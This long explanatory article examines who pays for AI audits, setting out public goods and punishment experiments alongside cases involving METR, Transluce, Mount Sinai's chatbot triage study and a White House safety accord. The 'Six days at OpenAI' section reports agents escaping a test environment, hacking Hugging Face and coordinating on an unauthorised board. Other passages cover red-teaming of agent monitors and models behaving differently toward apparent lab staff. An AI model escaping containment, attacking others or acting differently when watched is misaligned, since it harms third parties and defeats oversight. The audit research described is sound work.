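# Who pays for auditing deployed AI when everyone benefits

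## What is the free-rider problem in paying for AI audits?

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of its developer's safety practices, against stated questions or standards. The auditor is the person or organisation that carries it out. Audits take money and scarce expertise, and once the findings are public they help people who paid nothing, including the system's users, rival developers, regulators and bystanders. They would all like the audit to happen but would rather someone else paid for it. Someone who benefits while leaving the cost to others is called a free rider, and if everyone does this, the audit doesn't happen.

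One example is ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that answers medical questions and advises people how urgently they need care. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 and within weeks reported about 40 million daily users. In February, researchers at a New York medical school published what Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes as the first independent safety evaluation of the tool. They wrote 60 patient cases, asked three physicians to decide how urgent each one was, and ran every case under 16 conditions, such as changing the patient's race or adding a friend who played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 exchanges. In more than half of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the physicians thought necessary, an error doctors call under-triage. In one answer about an asthma patient, it listed early warning signs of respiratory failure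 but still advised waiting.

The team then put all 960 prompts and responses online for anyone to download, according to Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026). In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) soon ran the 60 basic cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave acceptable advice 85.8% of the time in the original multiple-choice format and 76.7% of the time when it answered in prose. Anthropic can now use this comparison, and Google can use the same one for two of its Gemini models, though neither company had to pay a physician to write a case.

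The second team also disputed the headline figure of "more than half", with some reason. It comes from 33 of 64 responses, which covered only four cases in 16 variants each. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic versions of those cases to their six models with the original prompt, the models under-triaged in 8 of 48 responses, all on a single asthma case. When the models answered in free text, the share rose to 50%, though every one of those errors was advice to seek care the same day, which the scoring scale counted as one step short of an emergency. OpenAI had made a related complaint, that people use the tool in conversations with follow-up questions, not in single prompts. None of this clears ChatGPT Health, which the second team did not test, but it does mean that nobody should quote 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. Everyone can use this correction for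 free too, although a second group of researchers had to do the work.

### Audits, red-teaming and incident reports

The Mount Sinai study might not count as an audit under a strict definition. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way of classifying audits, which is by who does the checking. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone the customer hires examines it. A third-party audit brings in an outside body for the purpose, typically with standards fixed beforehand. This scheme excludes academics, journalists and non-profits who investigate on their own initiative, even though Raji and colleagues credit such people with lawsuits, moratoriums and the redesign of deployed systems. The wider sense of "audit", which includes them, better suits a question about payment because they have no client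 to bill.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits for companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. This takes much more work than sending prompts to a chatbot, and it has to be repeated because developers keep changing their systems and a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

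Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, to find its flaws. It can be part of an audit, but auditors can also observe what a system does in ordinary use. Between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the Paris non-profit AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had made at users' request. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the group's report, states that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire and 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18. AI Forensics did not need to provoke Grok into making such images because users were already doing so.

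An incident report is an account of harm, or near harm, caused by an AI system, given to an authority, other developers or the public. The Grok affair also produced one, *EU Investigates X's AI Grok for Generating Non-Consensual Sexual Images* (2026), which appears in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It names the system, describes the harm and explains why the case qualifies as an incident. An audit can find a flaw before it hurts anyone, whereas an incident report usually starts from something that has already gone wrong. Both pose the same funding problem, because one party does the work and many others can use the result.

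### Is an audit a public good?

A public good, such as street lighting, benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. If a seller can exclude people who have not paid, the seller can charge for the good and sell it in an ordinary market.

Published audit findings meet both conditions. Once AI Forensics had published its count, it could not keep the press from using it, and the German broadcaster DW cited it when reporting that Ireland's data protection regulator had opened an investigation of Grok. DW's use of the number took nothing away from anyone else. Such benefits can spread widely. Raji and colleagues describe how the US standards agency NIST regularly tested facial recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. NIST began measuring them after *Gender Shades*, an outside audit by the Algorithmic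 Justice League, and found that the products could mistake an Asian or African American face for somebody else's up to 100 times as often as a white man's. Every buyer of facial recognition could use that finding.

Test questions are a partial exception, because developers may train on published ones, after which a good score no longer means much. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming for similar reasons. An auditor who publishes everything, as the Mount Sinai team did, gives the public more information now but may leave the next auditor with the cost of writing new test cases.

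If a developer hires an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, it can keep the findings from its rivals and everyone else. What it learns about its own product is then close to a private good, and it may well think that worth buying, because a flaw found before release costs less than a scandal after it. Other people still get some of the benefit. Brundage and colleagues point to pre-release tests by the British and American government AI institutes, which found safety problems that developers then fixed. Users of those products benefited from the fixes without reading any report. But they can't learn from a confidential report which products still need fixing.

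Certificates sit somewhere between. A developer that can show a buyer a clean audit may win a contract that its unaudited rival loses, and the rival gains nothing. Brundage and colleagues list several advantages of this type:

- an edge in procurement, above all with governments and regulated industries;
- easier access to insurance, since insurers get data with which to price the risk;
- evidence, if a case comes to court, that the company took reasonable care.

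These are arguments, not measurements, and several of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems. The size of the effect should therefore be treated with some caution, though its direction seems right. Buyers will pay for some audits without any special scheme.

How much a firm gains from paying for an audit depends partly on whether outsiders can tell a real certificate from an empty claim. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that used the language of audits for its own ends. It advertised itself as completely accurate across demographic groups, according to a methodology it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. If customers believe claims like that, a firm gains very little by paying for a thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues make the general point that when buyers cannot see the difference, careful developers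 bear higher costs while less careful ones make similar claims more cheaply. Somebody has to police the certificates, and that work also benefits everyone who relies on them.

An audit has both private and public benefits. The private benefits are those the payer can keep, such as winning a contract or quietly fixing an embarrassing bug. The public benefits are what others learn from the audit and any harm they avoid as a result. Developers have their own reasons to pay for the private benefits, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* finds no suitable way to fund the public ones, only philanthropy that is unpredictable and insufficient.

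### Five developers and one pot

Social scientists study the free-rider problem with the public goods game, an experiment in which players choose how much to pay into a common pot that is multiplied and shared equally. Suppose five AI developers can each pay 10 towards a programme of audits with public results. Every developer learns from every audit, so the programme is worth three times what it costs, and all five share that value equally whether or not they paid. Each payment of 10 therefore creates 30 in value, 6 for each developer, including the one who paid.

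| Developers who pay | Each payer nets | Each non-payer nets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | – |
| 4 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | −4 | 6 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If all five developers pay, each receives 30 and nets 20. If one drops out while the other four keep paying, it receives 24 and spends nothing, so it comes out 4 ahead. Withholding the money leaves a developer 4 better off however many of the others pay, because it would get back only 6 of the 10 it put in. But if all five withhold their money for this reason, each ends up with 0 instead of 20.

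With $n$ players and a multiplier $r$, each unit paid in returns $r/n$ to the person who paid it. Whenever $r$ is between 1 and $n$, each payment benefits the group as a whole but leaves the payer worse off. Here $r$ is 3 and $n$ is 5.

Real developers differ from these five in ways that could make them more or less willing to pay. A company with half the market might capture half the value of an audit programme, 15 out of every 30, and would then pay its 10 even if nobody else did. But the five developers in the game share the whole benefit, whereas in reality much of it goes to people outside the industry, such as the patient with asthma or the woman whose photograph a stranger has fed to Grok. A developer may give these people's gains little or no weight when deciding whether to pay.

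An audit's private benefits also change the calculation. Suppose a good audit also brings the developer who paid for it contracts worth 5, which no rival shares. Paying still loses 4 on the pot but now gains 5 in sales, so all five developers pay and the problem disappears. But suppose a superficial check, at a price of 3, would win the same contracts while teaching nobody anything. The superficial check leaves its buyer 2 ahead, while the proper audit leaves it 1 ahead. A developer that considers only its own finances buys the superficial check, and each of the other four loses the 6 it would have gained from a proper audit. Developers will therefore pay for the kind of audit that customers reward, which may not be the kind that finds the most.

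### Three tasks and two orders of free riding

Keeping deployed AI safe involves at least three separate tasks. Developers have to test their products, fix what is wrong and hold back releases that are not ready. Somebody has to find out which developers fail to do this, and somebody has to impose consequences on them, through a fine, a lawsuit or a lost contract. Audits do the second task but not the third, though the two are easy to confuse. Digital Health Insights noted that the US Food and Drug Administration loosened its guidance on certain AI products the day before ChatGPT Health launched, without directly addressing consumer health chatbots. The Mount Sinai team could find a problem with such a chatbot, but it was much less clear whose job it was to act on it.

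In Grok's case, a regulator did have responsibility for the third task. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January, under a law that allows fines of up to 6% of a company's global revenue.

Finding violators and penalising them are both public goods. If an auditor shows that one developer has been cutting corners, careful developers gain because buyers can now distinguish them from the careless one, and users who were about to trust the careless developer gain too. If a regulator then fines that developer, the warning reaches the whole industry. Nobody can limit the benefits of the safer conduct that follows to the people who paid for the investigation, and protecting one user does not leave less protection for others.

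Free riding comes in two orders. First-order free riding is enjoying a public good without contributing to it, as when a developer skimps on safety but benefits from the public trust in AI that other developers' care has earned. Second-order free riding is contributing to the good but leaving others to pay for enforcing contributions. A developer that does all its own safety work properly but pays nothing towards checking other developers' work is a second-order free rider, even though it breaks no rule and most people would call it a good company.

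The five developers can show the difference if the 10 now stands for safety work. Four do the work and net 14 each, while the fifth skips it and nets 24. A fine of 5 would bring the fifth down to 19, less than the 20 it would get by doing the work, so a reliable threat of that fine would be enough. But who imposes it? In the game that Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, analyse, the punishers together spend as much as the fines take away. Each of them pays

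$$\frac{(n-n_C)\,\alpha}{n_P}$$

where $n_C$ is the number of players who contributed, $n_P$ the number of those who also punish, and $\alpha$ the fine. If one careful developer acts alone it pays the full 5 and drops to 9. The other three careful developers stay at 14 and enjoy whatever good the fine does. If all four share the cost, each pays 1.25, but any one of them would save that 1.25 by leaving it to the other three. Chen and colleagues also let the punishers know at no cost who failed to contribute. Among AI developers that knowledge is what an audit has to supply, and the bill for it comes on top of the 5.

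The idea is older than this work on AI. The sociologist Pamela Oliver pointed out in 1980 that rewarding people for joining a collective effort, or punishing them for staying out, takes someone's resources, so providing the incentive raises the original problem again. In 1986 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi treated a system of sanctions as a public good and tested the idea in an experiment where players could pay into a punishment fund. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn used the phrase "second-order free-rider problem" in the title of a 1989 article.

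Researchers have since concentrated on two ways of organising the penalties. In peer punishment, individuals spend their own money to reduce the payoff of someone who did not contribute. A developer would be doing something similar if it paid to expose a careless rival. In pool punishment, players pay in advance into a fund for punishing those who do not contribute, as an industry would if it financed a standing inspectorate. The inspectorate needs its money before anyone knows who the violators will be, and each developer can still hope that the other four will provide it.

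## What do AI audits cost, and who pays for them now?

The five developers in the game faced a bill of 10 each. Auditors seldom publish their bills for real audits, but the available figures range from a few weeks of one person's time to more than $10 million for a single inquiry. The money now comes from the audited companies, private donors and governments, and some researchers work without any client. In nearly every case the developer also controls access to its models, records and staff, which the auditor can't buy elsewhere.

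### Staff, access, data and computing

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. METR's *Updates*, a running list of its publications, gives the staffing of two recent exercises. In one, which METR wrote up in March 2026, one employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In the other, a similar exercise at OpenAI in October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each worked for three weeks. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Three and six person-weeks is a modest amount of labour, though each exercise covered only one part of a developer's safety work.

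An audit of a whole developer would need many more people. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. A narrow audit probably requires less, but qualified people are scarce and developers want to hire them too. A year of this work costs millions even for a small nonprofit. When METR (2025) appealed for donations in November 2025, it said it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main workstreams (measuring capabilities, assessing risk and studying monitoring).

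Auditors spend little to get access, but developers take on risk and expense by granting it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note, among other risks, that even someone who can only send prompts through an API (an interface for other programs) may be able to extract a model's training data or train a copy of the model. Deeper access also takes employees' time. Chiodo says that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with nothing, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. The developer pays those people's wages while they talk to the auditor.

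An auditor that holds a developer's secrets has to guard them. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation of its size now has to defend itself against the kind of attackers who target AI companies.

The timing of an audit also affects its price. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is using the model internally. It calls for embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside a developer with nearly as much access as an employee. Apollo has an interest in this proposal, since it tests AI models and has already taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator.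 The argument about timing still holds, and it implies that each developer needs a standing team of auditors, where a short visit used to be enough.

Data means test cases and a system's answers to them. In the Mount Sinai study, the physicians' time was surely worth more than the computing behind the chatbot's replies. With agents, computing can be the larger expense. An agent may work for days and produce more text than any person could read, so the auditor needs other AI models to read it, which also costs money.

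### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI then let an outside team investigate how the agents had behaved and reasoned. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which beSpacific reposted from METR's report, the team consisted of two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee on contract to METR. Their visit to OpenAI's offices was planned for two days but grew to six in total, because OpenAI invited them back twice after gaps in the data.

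Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation of the breach and list the limits on it. The team could address only seven questions, which both sides had agreed on beforehand, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators also couldn't query the main model behind the attack. OpenAI had shut that model down after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either, so this restriction may have had little to do with keeping outsiders away. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except what the report pointed out.

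*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. The investigators spent them on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Three people were on site for six days, or at most 18 working days in total, so the computing came to at least $22,000 per working day, far more than a day's wages. The $400,000 is the list price, which an outsider would have had to pay. OpenAI's own cost of running the model was presumably lower.

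METR has since estimated that a rigorous two-month inquiry would cost over $10 million. This is 25 times the $400,000 in credits, although the comparison is loose because the credits don't cover the investigators' pay. It is also twice what METR had hoped to spend on an entire workstream in 2026. An outside organisation could hardly take on such an inquiry whenever something went wrong, unless a developer donated the computing or somebody had set the money aside in advance.

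### How far money can replace access

Some of an auditor's needs are for sale and some are not, so it matters whether one can make up for another. Goyal and colleagues tested this with simulated audits in which they varied three resources:

- access, from the model's final output alone, through its raw numerical scores, to the activity of its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation);
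- data, meaning the number of queries the auditor could make;
- compute, meaning the size of the auditor's own analysis model.

The auditor in each simulation was a probe, a small neural network that learned to answer one audit question from the information it received. The researchers trained probes at many combinations of access ($\ell$), data ($n$) and compute ($p$), and recorded the best result that any probe design achieved at each combination, $P(\ell, n, p)$. They looked for combinations that gave equally good audits. If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, the two resources can substitute for each other. If extra queries don't change the result at any level of access, there's no reason to pay for them.

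The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=0]\,\right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for a person with characteristics $x$, and $A$ is the person's group. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and used the probes to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. Data and compute affected accuracy more than access did. An auditor who can only submit applications and read the decisions can therefore estimate the gap reasonably well, provided someone pays for enough applications.

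The second task assumed a cheating developer, who answers an auditor's query with the model's output for a different input, perhaps one that makes the model look fairer. The probes had to distinguish honest responses from manipulated ones across 1,500 small classifiers. Access was decisive in this task, and the layers closest to the input helped most.

In the third task, the probes classified replies from four large language models as lies or not. Access to the first hidden layer was crucial, while deeper access added little and more data or compute helped modestly. On types of lie absent from the probes' training data, more access did not always improve results, but more compute still helped.

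A rich donor could therefore fund a better fairness audit by an outsider without the developer's cooperation, but the money would not help the outsider catch a developer that falsifies its answers. The results are hard to convert into dollars because the classifiers were tiny and the study measured compute by the size of the probe.

 The four language models were also ones whose internals anyone can download and inspect, which is not true of the leading commercial systems.

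### When the audited company pays

The largest sums in AI auditing fall under the auditee-pays model, in which the audited company chooses its auditor and pays the bill. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture have an agreement in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. If each invests $1 billion, spread evenly, the total is $400 million a year, enough for 40 inquiries of the size METR priced at $10 million.

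Accenture is putting in its own money too, presumably because it hopes to sell audits to other developers later. The two companies also announced a commercial partnership in December 2025. According to Anthropic, they would jointly fund a centre inside Accenture to design products for clients around Anthropic's Claude models. An auditor in that position could lose more than its audit fee if its relationship with the developer got worse. Anthropic itself has said that a different funding system would be better.

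Some of the benefit will stay with Anthropic. But if the money also trains auditors and produces methods that work on any model, other developers can hire those people and copy those methods without having paid for either. Anthropic would then be like the lone contributor in the game, unless its private gains cover the difference.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR works differently. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). METR takes no money from AI companies, so its donors pay the researchers' wages while Anthropic provides the access. In effect, a charity is subsidising the inspection of a commercial company, which makes more sense if the public gains most from the findings than if the company does.

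The terms of access have improved. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. For the newer arrangement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that evaluators see about as much as the company's own risk teams and have the right to publish. Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable.

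Chiodo told Krywko that an audit fails from the start if the company reserves any right to redact. That seems too strong, since a report on security flaws could help an attacker. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, makes the more practical objection that a company will decide what counts as proprietary on political and commercial grounds. Anthropic also granted this access voluntarily, and no public rule obliges it to renew it.

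### Donors and free credits

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, a large sum for a nonprofit that had been seeking $5 million per workstream the previous November. Seven inquiries at $10 million each would use nearly all of it, leaving almost nothing for METR's other research.

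METR makes one large exception to its rule against company money. It accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Developers charge for the use of a model by the token, a small unit of text. METR can't pay salaries with free tokens and can use them only on the models of the developer that gave them. But if OpenAI had refused to supply them for the Hugging Face inquiry, METR would have had to find $400,000 or read far fewer of the agents' records.

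Transluce, another nonprofit that tests AI systems, has a different funding policy. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* permits funding from developers and their employees if it is disclosed, but rules out any funding that gives the funder editorial control. In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves, and by November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations. Like METR, it may accept free computing, which it promises to disclose in the research that uses it.

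People who worked at two of the companies Transluce might audit supplied 38% of its income. They gave as individuals, and their employers could not have cancelled the gifts. The amount they give is still likely to depend on how well those companies do, particularly if the donors' wealth consists of shares in them. Transluce publishes the percentages, which lets readers judge for themselves, and few auditors disclose this much. METR avoids the problem with a stricter rule, but has to turn away some of the people most likely to give.

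A few large donors can also dominate an organisation's budget. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and tests models' abilities, depends on the same sort of philanthropy, though it doesn't audit companies the way METR does. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three gifts from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in 2026, totalling about $26 million. One was $600,000 for computing, and METR's six days at OpenAI would have cost two thirds of that at list prices.

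Donors partly solve the free-rider problem by paying for audits that mostly benefit other people. But they choose which problems to fund, and they can move their money to another cause without owing chatbot users an explanation.

### Governments

Taxes make everyone contribute, including people who would rather let others pay. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test advanced models with public money. The British government gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million in 2023. In 2024 the US Congress allotted up to $10 million to the body that later became CAISI. Both figures are starting sums, not current budgets.

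Public money also goes to auditors outside government. The British institute is among METR's donors, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems.

Governments can free ride on one another, though. When British taxpayers fund tests of an American model and the developer fixes a flaw as a result, users in every country get the safer model. Each government then has some reason to wait for another to do the testing, much as the five developers did. A government may still pay because it wants its own experts and doesn't trust a foreign report. Those reasons are strongest for national security and weaker for problems such as bad medical advice.

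### Researchers without a client

No client pays researchers such as the Mount Sinai team for their audits, but a university, hospital or grant usually covers their salaries. They can publish what they like and need no developer's approval to begin. However, they have access only to the output that users see, which suits the fairness audits in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues much better than a search for falsified answers.

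Outside evaluators have the advantage of seeing a product as its customers do. In August 2026 Transluce reported that models behaved differently when its researchers changed only the user's apparent identity and kept the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at an AI lab. An embedded evaluator with an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Paying for more embedded evaluators would not remove the need for people who test the product as ordinary customers.

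### The White House accord

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on how they would supervise their own AI. The signatories of this "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), though other accounts replace xAI with SpaceX, which now includes it. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The four-point accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

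It set no dates at first. Those came in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force (also described in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

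The word "hire" suggests that each company will pick and pay its own auditor, but the deadlines come with no minimum budget and no body to approve the choice. The scope is also open, so a company could ask its auditor to examine every model it runs or to read one policy document. There is no date by which the auditor must finish. A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the White House and may be embarrassed, but the accord is voluntary and carries no fine.

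A superficial check would satisfy this pledge as well as a thorough one, so the signatories have the same reason as the five developers to buy the cheaper check. Companies that didn't sign can benefit from any public trust the accord creates without hiring an auditor. The signatories may still choose thorough checks, and Anthropic had already gone further than the accord requires by the time the deadlines appeared.

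OpenAI's response shows how loosely the wording can be read. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, among them METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI presented this as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this is plausible and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, which was to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. If OpenAI has retreated from that stronger promise, it could do so because it alone decides what its assessors may see.

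### Who can stop an audit

| Payer | Who benefits | Who can withdraw the money | Who can withdraw the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited company, as with Anthropic and Accenture | The company first; customers and rivals if findings or methods spread | The company, or an auditor that invests its own money | The company |
| Developer giving free credits, as OpenAI did for METR | The auditor, the developer and readers of the published findings | The developer | The developer |
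| Donors, as with METR and Transluce | Mostly the public, and the developers whose flaws come to light | Each donor | The developer |
| Governments, as with the British institute and CAISI | The public at home and abroad, and developers | Legislatures and ministers | The developer, unless a law compels it to cooperate |
| Universities and nonprofits working without a client | The public, rival developers and other researchers | The employer or grantmaker | The developer, by closing accounts or changing its terms of use |

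## Will individuals pay to punish those who break the rules?

Researchers who test a chatbot without a client spend their own time or their employer's money, and the company they expose may lose customers. The equivalent in the experiments is peer punishment. A player who cares only about money would never punish anyone, but many people do, at least in a laboratory. Whether punishment helps depends largely on how the people punished respond.

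### Four students and a shared project

Fehr and Gächter reported the standard experiment in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). They divided 112 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per period to keep or put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so it was worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who contributed it. The students played ten periods this way, and another ten in which they could also see what each member had contributed and buy punishment points against any of them. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that period. One point cost 1 token and two cost 2, but five cost 9 and ten cost 30.

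Suppose three members contribute all their tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. The project pays everyone 24, so the free rider ends up with 44 and the others with 24. The free rider would have earned 32 by contributing everything too, and so gained 12 by free riding. If each of the other three spends 1 token on one punishment point, the free rider loses 30% and drops to 30.8, slightly less than the 32 from contributing.

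Each player would still be better off keeping the token than spending it on punishment. Punishment can't change contributions already made. It might improve the free rider's behaviour in later periods, but the tenth period is the last, so a self-interested player won't punish then. If everyone knows this, a threat made in the ninth period has no effect on the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Nobody should ever punish, and the option to do so should make no difference to contributions.

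It made a large difference. The table shows average contributions out of 20 for groups that stayed together and for groups that the computer reshuffled every period.

| Groups | All periods, no punishment | All periods, with punishment | Last period, no punishment | Last period, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The reshuffled groups are the better test of whether people punish without expecting anything back, because if a free rider behaved better afterwards, strangers would almost always be the ones to benefit. In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 follow-up, no player met the same person twice, and more than four in five still punished somebody at least once in six periods.

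Players mostly punished people who gave less than others. In the fixed groups of the first experiment, a person who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which took away about two thirds of their earnings for that period. When players punished someone who had given less than the full 20 tokens, that person gave more in the next period 89% of the time. Fehr and Gächter attribute the willingness to punish to a strong dislike of being the "sucker" who contributes while others free ride.

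Punishment also destroys money, because both the punisher and the person punished lose some. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it only from the fourth period, and reshuffled groups only in the last two periods. By the final period, the advantage was about 20% for fixed groups and 10% for reshuffled ones. For groups to earn more, the threat has to become credible enough that people seldom need to carry it out.

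Punishment also has to be cheap. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, an experiment on successive generations of players, contributions stayed high when punishing someone cost 1 cent but fell to a relatively low level after nine generations when it cost 5 cents. An outside audit of a chatbot can take months of skilled work, so the Zurich results probably overstate the chance that individuals would pay for one.

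### The regress

If one of the three contributors leaves the punishing to the other two, she becomes a second-order free rider, keeping 24 while they end up with 23. The original free rider then receives only two points and has 35.2 left, so free riding is worthwhile again unless somebody buys another point. Henrich and Boyd point out that second-order free riders earn more than punishers, so people who imitate success will imitate them. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* explains that cooperators who don't punish then gradually displace those who do, until the group is again vulnerable to ordinary free riders.

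The group could also punish those who fail to punish free riders. But that costs something too, and a player can avoid this extra cost by punishing only free riders. Someone would then have to punish that player, and so on without end. Each step also requires more information. The students in Zurich could see who had contributed but not who had punished whom, so they couldn't have blamed anyone for failing to punish. Among AI companies, it would be odd, and perhaps unfair, to penalise a developer for never criticising a competitor.

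*Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* first measured how cooperative each player was and then let the players punish one another. Players inclined to free ride on others' cooperation still did their share of the punishing, which suggests that a developer with a poor safety record might still be quite willing to expose its rivals.

Panchanathan and Boyd, in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, describe a further problem for models in which successful strategies spread. Once everyone contributes, nobody needs to punish. In the Zurich game all four players would earn 32, whether or not they would have been willing to punish a free rider. Those willing to punish then have no advantage, and their number can fall unnoticed. Mistakes make this worse. If a contributor sometimes fails to contribute by accident, the punishers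 pay to respond and the others don't, so the punishers earn slightly less. Eventually deliberate free riders can take over.

The same uncertainty would arise if the AI industry went several years without a scandal. Developers might be behaving well because outsiders would otherwise expose them, or the outsiders might have stopped looking. A donor who sees only clean reports could reasonably wonder whether the money is still needed.

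### Two ways out, and what they assume

Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and colleagues argued in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003) that the second-order problem is much smaller than the first-order one. A student in Zurich who stopped contributing gained 12 tokens however well the others behaved. A punisher pays only when somebody breaks the rule. If each of the other $n-1$ players breaks it with probability $v$, and punishing one of them costs $k$, the expected cost is

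$$(n-1)\,v\,k = 3 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 0.15$$

tokens per period in a group of four where each player fails to contribute 5% of the time. A weak force could make up for a loss of 0.15 but not for one of 12. In the simulations by Boyd and colleagues, that force is competition between groups. Groups with many punishers cooperate better, win more conflicts and have their habits copied. Henrich and Boyd rely instead on a slight tendency to do whatever most people do.

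This argument works best when violations are already rare, and getting to that point is expensive for a group. It also depends on competition between groups, but the leading AI developers mostly share one market and one public reputation. A bigger problem for audits is that the argument assumes looking for violations is free, when an auditor has to pay for the search even if every developer turns out to be careful.

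Panchanathan and Boyd propose a form of punishment that costs the punisher nothing. In their model people first decide whether to contribute to a group project. Afterwards they go through rounds in which one random member needs help and the others choose whether to give it. Players called Shunners refuse to help anyone who didn't contribute. Refusing saves them the cost of helping, and the others don't hold it against them, so a Shunner does better than someone who helps everybody. Free riders can't invade a group of Shunners if

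$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{1-e}{1-w}\,(b-c)(1-we) > C$$

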